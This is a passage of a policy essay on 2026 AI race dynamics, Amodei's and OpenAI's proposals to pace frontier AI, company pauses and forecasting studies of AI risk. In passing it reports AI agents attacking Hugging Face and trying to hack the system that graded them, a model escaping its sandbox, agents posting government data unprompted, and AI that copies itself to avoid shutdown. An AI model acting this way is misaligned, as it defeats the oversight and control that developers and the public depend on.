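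Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest that the United States prepare for whatever happens in the race, without trying to win it or slow it down. They want the country to make its AI industry more resilient and find ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. These measures would be useful in either game, but they offer little protection against an AI that escapes human control.

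### How far ahead the United States is

Chinese companies own about 5% of the world's AI computing power, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI cited in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026). That is half the share that "AI 2027" gave China. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A share of computing power also doesn't translate directly into months of lead, because a country with few chips can stay close behind if it can copy the leader.

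Hyams says much of China's progress comes from distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the stronger models are American, China advances at roughly the American pace and would probably slow down if the United States did. Hyams has an interest in this conclusion as a board member of a political committee that campaigns for AI guardrails, but the mechanism is plausible. It also implies that China will stay close behind as long as American companies keep selling access to their best models.

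This affects the delay test, in which a year's delay raised the rival's chance of leading by five points. That added 20 million deaths, just enough to make the delay not worthwhile. If the rival mostly copies, the increase might be only one point, which would add 4 million deaths. The delay would then save 80 million lives and lose 66 million, so it would be worthwhile.

Washington hasn't consistently acted as if the race were close. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened export controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that by September 2026 the licensed chips still weren't reaching China. In November the United States tightened its limits on chip exports again, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum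 Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

A long lead makes the leading country more willing to pause, but it can make the country behind less willing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause to make their AI safe. A state that pauses slows down but stays in the contest. The paper's formulas imply that when the states are level and the winner takes everything, each should pause if the other does, as long as losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

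Suppose one state is far enough ahead to have a 90% chance of winning. It should pause, even if its rival races, once losing control is about as bad as a safe win is good. The rival should join the pause only when losing control is 3.7 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between those values, the leader pauses and the rival sees the pause as its only chance to overtake. These figures assume fairly low uncertainty about the technology, but they suggest that if the American lead is long, a successful pause depends mostly on what China's leaders believe.

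### What China's leaders want

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the claim that China is racing to superintelligence almost entirely to "US-associated actors". They also note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies with an interest in avoiding government interference.

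The best evidence on the other side comes from Chinese business. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, announced a road map to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. This shows that a large Chinese company wants to build superintelligence, but not that the government has ordered anyone to build it first. The same distinction applies in the United States, where several companies also want to build superintelligence.

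Chinese officials have also expressed fear of AI. Hyams reports that Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, argued in September 2026 that AI threatens Communist Party rule and called for more control over it. If the party fears losing power to AI, it has a selfish reason for restraint, which is more believable than a declaration of goodwill. But Chen could want tight control over what Chinese citizens do with AI and still want the state to have the most powerful system in the world.

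Public statements can't rule out a secret program, and China's aims may depend on what the United States does. Rendall and colleagues warn that if Americans keep talking about a race, China may feel compelled to join one. In the assurance game, the fear of a race would then be self-fulfilling, since each country races only because it expects the other to.

### What inspectors can detect

Inspectors can find computers more easily than they can tell what the computers are doing. Satellites can spot large data centers, which also use a lot of electricity. Hendrycks and colleagues say chips could measure signal delays to locate themselves to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, close enough to show whether they are in the right country. Tamper-evident cameras could confirm that declared chips stay where they are. These methods would make it hard to hide a huge new facility.

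It is much harder to know what happens inside a facility that a country has declared. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who find that arms control works best when inspectors can easily distinguish military from civilian uses of a technology and when the technology isn't widely used in the rest of the economy. Otherwise, inspectors need so much access that they learn other secrets. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the largest data centers and nobody would depend on it yet.

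That argument is partly convincing. A company that trains leading models also sells access to them, and a data center looks the same from above whether it is training a model or serving customers. Inspectors would have to go inside to tell the difference. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could one day examine a site's code and report only whether it complied, so that no human would see anything confidential, but they call this speculative.

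Like Scher and colleagues, Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make large data centers unnecessary, so counting chips can support a ban for years but can't support a permanent one by itself.

Imperfect inspections can still be useful. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 30% chance that China is complying, and that inspectors would find a secret project 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance that China is complying rises to 68%. In the payoff table, that is enough for American restraint if the risk of catastrophe is 20%, but not if it is 12%. A government that thinks the risk is higher can accept weaker inspections, so better evidence about AI risk could help a treaty as much as better inspections would.

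### The talks of 2026

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes talks between government teams in September as the two countries' first AI dialogue. Xi then visited the White House, where he urged safeguards and Trump resisted them, The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’* (2026).

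At the September summit, both governments committed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews. The American text uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, where the Chinese text uses "AI". Neither quoted passage mentions limits on training, inspections or penalties.

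Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance reported that they agreed to set "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. On the same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump had rejected global regulation.

The incident channel could still be valuable. If an American AI broke into a Chinese network during a test, officials could use the channel to explain that the break-in was an accident before China treated it as an attack. That would matter even more if the two countries began to rely on threats of sabotage. The channel would also help in an assurance game, where each side needs to know what the other is doing, but it would not help much in a prisoner's dilemma.

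Trump's opposition to regulation may therefore be a bigger obstacle than the lack of inspectors. If he opposes it because he thinks the risk is about 5%, the United States will race regardless of what China does. China would then be better off racing too, even if Xi puts the risk at 20%.

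## The 2026 dispute among AI company leaders over slowing down

While the United States and China held talks, the leaders of the top AI companies argued about slowing down. Dario Amodei of Anthropic changed his advice during that argument. In January 2026 he called stopping or substantially slowing AI "untenable". In September he wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. In November he explained how the law could require this, but he still rejected a pause.

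### Amodei in January, June and September

Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, wrote in January that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away. He meant AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He objected to slowing down because, as Puel (2026) summarized in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, autocracies would keep developing AI without restraint if democracies held back. Amodei thought export controls on chips might give democracies a little room to be more careful. Otherwise he wanted governments to intervene "as surgically as possible". He saw a decent chance that much stronger action would become necessary, but thought it would require better evidence of imminent danger.

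By June, Amodei wanted binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed regulating advanced models like aircraft. Outside testers would check each model for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss-of-control risks, and for the ability to automate AI research. The government could block its release. He wrote that powerful AI would probably arrive if current trends continued for another year or two, which was close to the date he had given in January. He thought the most powerful systems might eventually need to be regulated like nuclear materials, but he didn't want policy to get ahead of the danger.

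Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12. He was alarmed by the faster progress that came from AI-run research, and by how OpenAI's agents had behaved when they attacked Hugging Face in July. Agents had sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned than this one, could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He urged every company to act as if the incident had been its own.

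Amodei's position changed partly because his forecast did. His date for powerful AI stayed about the same, but he came to expect faster progress and worse behavior on the way there. He also changed his view of what delay would achieve, now that researchers have informative models to study.

He didn't lower his estimate of the harm from waiting, which is unusually high for someone who wants to slow AI down. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Even so, his new advice easily passes the delay test if there is no rival. Suppose the risk is 10%, the bottom of the range he has given, and two more years of safety work would cut it by a third. The work would then save 267 million lives on average, while 124 million people would die ordinary deaths during the delay.

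Amodei also remained unwilling to let authoritarian states lead in AI. In the November essay, he gave this as one of his reasons for rejecting a pause, along with the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't.

This change is consistent with his January essay, in which he wrote that stronger evidence would justify stronger measures. But he never said how much evidence would be enough, so an outsider can't tell whether the events of the summer met a standard he already had or led him to adopt a new one.

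### The three-step plan and the American lead

In September Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order. One, which Anthropic adopted immediately, is for companies to give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Some bank supervisors already work this way. Another is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments, since some of this coordination is legally difficult. The most ambitious is for democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

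A slowdown by democracies alone probably can't provide the year or two that Amodei wants. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter post about the November essay, that Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If the lead is nine months and American companies halve their speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed, China catches up after 18 months. In that time the Americans make only nine months' worth of progress, so they gain nine months for safety work. The gain equals the original lead however much the Americans slow down, and a gentler slowdown only spreads it over a longer period.

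The United States could gain more time by slowing China as well. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports, and the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) lists three bills he supports for this purpose in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If Chinese companies mostly copy American models, as Hyams argues, they would slow down somewhat without being forced to.

China could also agree to slow down. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* reported in December that Amodei thought a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, though he doubted such an agreement would last. So he objects mainly to pausing while China continues. In assurance game terms, he would like mutual restraint but doesn't expect it to hold.

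### Five principles for a law

The November essay is more specific about what American law should require. Its rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, meaning those with the most capable models:

1. Companies assess the risks of a frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, as well as before they release it.
2. A government agency, or testers it licenses, examines frontier models and can block a release or an internal training run.
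3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies.
4. Companies wait for a set period before they use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. The government blocks the training or deployment of any model that passes a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

In a follow-up post, Parekh points out that the powers to test models and to enforce thresholds together come close to a license to train. In June, Amodei asked only for the power to block releases. In September, he also considered limiting the computing power companies use to make models more capable. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer.

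Amodei rejects a pause, but the law he proposes would require a company whose safety work fell behind to stop training until it caught up. This is a conditional pause for one company at a time, and its effectiveness would depend on the tests that trigger it.

The waiting period is meant to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days for the law, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. During the wait, a company can use the new model for safety and security work and continue its other research with older models. The wait therefore delays research only a little when the new model is only slightly better. If the old model makes research 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it twice as fast, a 14-day wait sets the company back by about two days and a 90-day wait by about two weeks.

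The wait matters much more if progress becomes explosive. If a new model did research ten times as fast as the one before it, a 14-day wait would delay progress by almost 13 days and a 90-day wait by 81. The wait also limits how often AI can improve itself. Even if training a successor took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 rounds of improvement a year, and a 90-day wait would allow four. People couldn't carefully study 26 new models a year, so Anthropic's 14-day version would test the procedure more than it would slow progress.

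Mowshowitz agrees with much of the proposal, including Amodei's insistence that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that obeying the rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. He mainly objects to Amodei's belief that careful companies can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz considers even the best current practice "woefully inadequate". The two men could agree on when superintelligence will arrive and how dangerous it would be to build it carelessly, and still disagree about whether to build it carefully or wait.

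### The other leaders

According to Parekh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed with Amodei within hours of the September essay. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most AI chips, disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also opposed a coordinated slowdown.

Those who agreed with Amodei don't all share his timeline. At Davos in January 2026, Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2026 or 2027, while Hassabis gave about even odds of AGI by the end of the decade. Both supported pacing, although their forecasts were years apart. OpenAI's view is closer to Amodei's. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) paraphrases its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as expecting recursive self-improvement in a few years and thinking nobody is ready for it. Altman says he supports shared rules because people must stay in control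 of the future and companies shouldn't fall behind for being careful.

Huang doesn't share the forecast of danger. At a conference in Paris in June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and argued that developers make technology safe by working in the open. Someone who thinks the danger is small and that secrecy adds to it has little reason to slow down, so these views are enough to explain his disagreement with Amodei.

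Zuckerberg opposes a slowdown even though he wrote in his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence* that developing superintelligence was "now in sight". The letter is mostly about who will control the technology. He wants individuals to have superintelligence of their own and objects to directing it centrally. Someone who fears central control could see a coordinated slowdown, run by a few companies or a government, as part of the danger. The letter acknowledges new safety concerns but gives no probability of catastrophe, so he and Amodei may also disagree about the risk, even though both expect superintelligence soon.

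President Trump rejected any slowdown, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot and would stay ahead. He considers fears about AI overblown, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both value a lead partly because the leader can give up some of it for safety, so a large lead is an odd reason for refusing to slow down. Trump's conclusion makes more sense if he thinks the delay would achieve nothing, a belief that follows from his view of the risk. His government has still supported some of Amodei's plan. AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which, according to Amodei, called for industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators.

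### Employees and protesters

The executives were following their own staff. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) dates the *Pacing the Frontier* petition to July, two months before Amodei's essay, and reports 1,134 signatures from AI company employees. More have signed since. The signatories asked for the tools to slow down, not for a halt.

Jacob Coxon went further and resigned from Anthropic a few days before Amodei published. Evan Hubinger shared his fears and could see much of the same evidence, but stayed. They disagreed about whether working there would make the outcome better or worse.

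Amodei's essay didn't satisfy Coxon's side. On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Coxon spoke at the protest, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Days earlier, a coalition organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

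### OpenAI's capability limits

On November 30, hours after Amodei published his principles, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits of their own in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI but want to limit how far superintelligence exceeds human ability. Each limit could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before exceeding a limit. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

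They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the correct next word an average probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words. If the average rises to 50%, perplexity falls to 2. (The average is geometric, and models actually predict pieces of words.) Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and usually measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text.

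Perplexity has an advantage over a limit on computing power, such as the one in MIRI's treaty, because it would reflect at least some of the improvement from more efficient training. A METR employee makes this argument in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), noting that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from efficiency.

Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures in November, although he acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomed the idea and offered to work on shared measures, but warned against basing a limit on loss.

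After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. Much of a model's skill at coding and science comes from this stage, and pretraining loss doesn't measure it. A company that had reached the limit could therefore stop pretraining and use its remaining computing power for reinforcement learning, which would make its models better at AI research without exceeding the limit. Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning in general. By his account, though, Pachocki wanted limits based on loss "and other measurements", so Kaplan's criticism applies mainly to a rule that used loss alone.

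Enforcement is a larger gap. OpenAI's post says that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but it doesn't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule. Amodei wants Congress to create an agency that can stop a training run. Without such an agency, a company that suspected its rivals of cheating would have no inspectors to help and would face the same choice as the United States and China in the payoff table.

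### What the companies had done by December

Both companies had also taken steps of their own by the time they published these proposals.

| When | Company | Step |
|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI | Paused frontier training and moved resources to safety |
| Late September | OpenAI | Paused training again, along with testing of its most capable models |
| From September | Anthropic | Began working with embedded evaluators |
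| By late November | Anthropic | Moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Announced the 14-day wait and a pause in general releases of new frontier models |

OpenAI paused because of problems with its own AI systems. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links the summer pause to an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The September pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. In one case, they found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was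 confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as AI developed.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, and would extend the delay if necessary. The company says no incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

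A six-week delay is substantial for Anthropic but may have little effect on the world. If AGI arrived six weeks later everywhere, about 7 million people would die in that time, and the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.09 percentage points. But if Anthropic waits and its competitors don't, AGI may arrive on nearly the same date. The delay would then cause few deaths, and any safety benefit would be mostly limited to Anthropic's own model.

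Anthropic's pause in releases is a separate measure. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company wants its safety and security measures to keep up with its development. Parekh says the pause will last until Anthropic's systems for detecting misuse improve. The pause protects the public from misuse of new models, but it does much less about recursive self-improvement, because a company can use an unreleased model for its own research. If companies withheld their best models for long, outsiders would also know less about how capable AI had become.

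The evaluators are supposed to fill that gap, but early experience with them is mixed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on it. Anthropic has also published some figures itself in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its research AI carries out, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

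### Who gains from slowing down

Many critics think commercial interest explains these positions better than beliefs about risk. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the race against OpenAI, had made a profit for two quarters in a row, and was preparing to go public.

A slowdown can benefit the leading company. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of its closest competitor and every company halves its speed. The competitor now needs six months to reach the point where Anthropic is today, so Anthropic can sell the better product for twice as long. This explanation also fits the timing of Amodei's change of position. He opposed slowing down in January and supported it in September, and according to Karpf, Anthropic was ahead by then.

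But under the capability threshold Amodei proposed in November, the leading company would reach the limit first and have to stop while the others caught up. That would hurt Anthropic unless its safety work was also ahead and let it pass the threshold sooner. Amodei presumably thinks its safety work would be ahead, since he has long presented Anthropic as the careful company. The rule would therefore reward a quality he believes his company has, so his proposal is consistent with both sincerity and self-interest.

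Self-interest could also explain either position the other executives might take, so it doesn't help predict their views. A company that is behind might welcome a slowdown because it would stop the leader from pulling further ahead, or oppose one because it would prevent the company from catching up. Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that trail the leaders, and they took opposite sides. In 2023, Musk both signed the letter calling for a six-month pause and founded an AI company.

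Huang's interest is easier to identify. Parekh notes that a limit on computing power would directly reduce demand for chips, while capability thresholds would not. Tighter export controls would also cost Nvidia sales to China. Huang may sincerely believe the danger is small, but he would have strong commercial reasons to oppose much of Amodei's plan even if he thought the danger was large.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. If all the companies trained fewer models, each could save a lot of money without losing customers to a better product. But the leaders' later proposals fit this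 theory poorly, because a cartel would be unlikely to ask the government to put inspectors in its offices and give an agency the power to shut down its research.

The suit could still affect what the companies are willing to do together. Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would adopt the limits on its own, which may carry less legal risk than a joint agreement.

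Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after Amodei announced the six-week delay, but this is weak evidence that investors reward caution. Nolan reports that rumors had spread over the weekend about a breakthrough by Anthropic in using AI to defeat encryption, and investors may have been reacting to those instead.

Anthropic's redactions are equally hard to interpret. The company told METR that it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. A company would withhold that information whether it wanted to slow the whole field down or stay ahead of competitors.

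The employees' actions are harder to explain by self-interest. AI companies commonly pay their staff partly in shares, so many of the people who signed the July petition stood to lose money if governments used the tools they asked for. Coxon gave up his job two months before Anthropic's shares began trading. OpenAI's pauses also worked against its commercial interests, and the company says the September one came "at a real competitive cost". But OpenAI also had its reputation to protect after its agents attacked another company, so its pauses are weaker evidence of concern about catastrophe than the petition is.

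Karpf grants for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine, and agrees with him that competition is making AI more dangerous. His main objection would apply even if every executive were sincere. He doesn't think the industry should police itself, because companies pursue profit unless regulation changes what is profitable. Amodei's November proposals would meet much of this objection by giving a government agency the final word. Until Congress creates that agency, Anthropic decides how long to wait and when to resume. Amodei describes its voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so the company can drop the 14-day wait whenever a competitor gets too close.

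## Tests of whether the two sides share a forecast

Vera and Tom both expect AGI in 2029, but they may disagree about what 2031 will look like. Vera might expect AI to be inventing weapons and medicines faster than people can follow, while Tom expects better office software. In that case they don't share a forecast, and that difference is enough to explain why they disagree about policy.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks most of the dispute is like this. She writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she suspects many people who aren't especially worried about AI expect AGI very soon but think AI will take a very long time to change the physical world. She asks readers to suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop physical technology such as batteries, robots and industrial chemicals. She then asks how many years of progress,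 at the old human rate, those fields would make in each calendar year.

On a fast view of takeoff, AI improves itself for some months until it far surpasses people, then needs only days, weeks or months to create technology that would have taken people centuries. On a slow view, AI must first automate the physical parts of its own supply chain, but the world still becomes unrecognizable within years. Cotra thinks most skeptics expect no takeoff and believe AI will only make research modestly faster or keep it from slowing down.

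A country six months ahead in AI would be six months ahead in weapons if technology kept advancing at the old rate, but 50 years ahead if each calendar year brought a century of progress. Fifty years is about twice the gap between the two sides in the Gulf War. A slowdown would also help more if progress were that fast, because people would otherwise have almost no time to adapt to one century's inventions before the next century's arrived.

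In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Cotra said that skeptics of explosive growth cite the past 150 years, when electricity, television and computers arrived and growth in the richest economies stayed at about 2% a year. She said those who expect explosive growth look back 10,000 years and see growth rising from perhaps 0.1% a year to 2%. Some people, she said, expect AGI in 2030 and still think 2050 will differ from today only about as much as today differs from 2000.

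Even some company leaders may fit her description. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) groups Altman and Amodei with people who mostly expect slower progress. Both had predicted dramatic advances within a few years, but their essays described a future in which AI automates most jobs without completely upending the economic and geopolitical order. Amodei's 2026 warnings, which came after the paper, fit this grouping less well.

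People who expect little from AGI have less reason to hurry it, as well as less reason to be cautious. If AGI would prevent only one in twenty ordinary deaths, a year's delay would mean about 3 million more deaths, and the delay would be justified if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.04 of a percentage point. Tom wants AGI early because he expects it to save a great many people, so he can't also believe that it will change very little. Cotra's argument therefore explains indifference to AI risk better than it explains enthusiasm for acceleration.

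People who agree about the risk can still disagree about the value of a pause if they expect different gaps between AGI and superintelligence. Suppose Vera and Tom both put the risk at 10%, but she expects superintelligence six months after AGI and he expects it six years after. If researchers learn most from studying AGI itself, a one-year pause after AGI arrives would triple their time to study it on Vera's forecast and add only a sixth on Tom's. She would therefore expect the pause to help far more than he would.

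### People who agree about takeoff too

The strongest counterexample to Cotra's claim about takeoff speed is the disagreement between Aschenbrenner and the "AI 2027" team. Both expected superintelligence within about a year of AGI, yet he wants to race to build it and most of them want to delay it, so takeoff speed can't explain the difference. But Cotra was mainly explaining why some people aren't worried, and Aschenbrenner is worried, so the example limits her claim without refuting it.

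Cotra forms a similar pair with Scher and colleagues. She told Wiblin that once AI automates AI research, there may be a year or less before uncontrollably powerful superintelligence. She is still "fairly optimistic" about using each generation of AI to help control the next, a plan that many people who are more worried dismiss. Scher and colleagues also doubt it and want a halt.

Fear of a fast takeoff can even be a reason to hurry. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out this argument for OpenAI's early strategy. Cotra has the same fear but would rather slow down. The two positions differ on what makes takeoff fast, and neither a date for AGI nor a takeoff forecast answers that question.

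### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, to find out what divides people who fear AI from people who don't. They recruited 11 skeptics who had each put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. Nine were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, and two were experts in relevant fields. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well. The organizers expected this group to put the risk above 10%, and started their search for its members with recommendations from the study's funder, Open Philanthropy.

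The study deliberately chose groups that disagreed about risk, so it is only partly relevant to people who agree about risk and still want opposite policies. It is more useful for showing whether people can share near-term forecasts and still disagree about the risk of catastrophe.

The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on a forum, and held one-on-one video calls every two weeks in which each had to summarize the other's position. They also helped generate about 250 possible cruxes, or questions whose answers would change their minds about the risk.

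Hardly anyone changed sides. The skeptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 (extinction or a collapse lasting a million years) rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI rather than to the skeptics' arguments.

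Both groups could summarize the opposing arguments well, so misunderstanding alone doesn't explain their disagreement. However, one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the skeptics' description of the concerned position left out the argument that survival requires many things to go right. Adversarial collaborations like this one often change participants' beliefs little. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of answers reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% called it complicated.

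In the delay test, these risk estimates are enough to produce opposite advice. With a 0.12% risk, a year's delay isn't worthwhile even if it removes the risk entirely, because that would save on average about 10 million people now alive, far fewer than die in an ordinary year. With a 20% risk, a year's delay is worthwhile even if it removes only a twenty-fifth of the danger. Yet one skeptic thought a 1% chance of most people dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. So people with very different risk estimates can give the same advice, just as Vera and Tom can give different advice while agreeing about the risk.

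### Similar forecasts for 2030

On half of the 36 questions about events by 2030, the two groups' medians were within ten percentage points of each other. Some of those gaps are still large in relative terms. For example, the groups gave 9% and 0.2% to a pair of increasingly deadly AI disasters, a 45-fold difference. The table shows some of the forecasts and how likely each group thought an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened.

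| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, skeptics | Catastrophe risk if it happens, concerned | Catastrophe risk if it happens, skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US growth averages over 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.1% |
| A six-month pause | 5% | 3% | 9% | 0.09% |
| War between major powers | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Mandatory tests before AI models are deployed | 80% | 10% | 21% | 0.1% |
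| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |

The question about a pause is the most relevant to policy. The concerned group put the risk at 9% if a six-month pause happened and about 22% if it didn't. If the pause itself caused the whole difference, it would be over 30 times as effective as the delay test requires. But Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants' estimates reflected everything they would infer from a pause, including that governments had begun to take AI seriously. The figures therefore don't measure what a pause would achieve. The question hardly mattered for the skeptics, because even if the pause caused the whole difference in their estimates, it would reduce the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

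The question in the last row of the table was the best crux for bringing the groups together. Learning the answer would, in expectation, narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. A positive finding would raise the skeptics' median risk estimate tenfold, but they thought such a finding very unlikely.

Part of the reason is that someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't also see more than a 10% chance that evidence will raise her estimate above 1%, because her estimate would then already be above 0.1%. The skeptics did say that real demonstrations of dangerous behavior would sway them more than theory. OpenAI's agents have since attacked another company, so the skeptics' views may have changed.

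The long-run forecasts are the best support for Cotra's argument. Both groups put about a 90% chance on AI surpassing people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Someone who expects powerful AI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2090 can both give 90% by 2100, so different dates could explain some of the gap, but they would leave centuries of it unexplained.

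Forecasts for a single year seem even less useful for telling the camps apart. Epoch AI compared people's predictions for AI in 2025 and found that those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Accurately predicting benchmarks a year ahead is therefore little help in deciding whose forecast for the following decade to trust.

### What surveys have asked

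To find out whether forecasts explain policy views, a survey has to ask the same people about both. AI Impacts ran an early survey of this kind in the fall of 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues, about 15% of those contacted.

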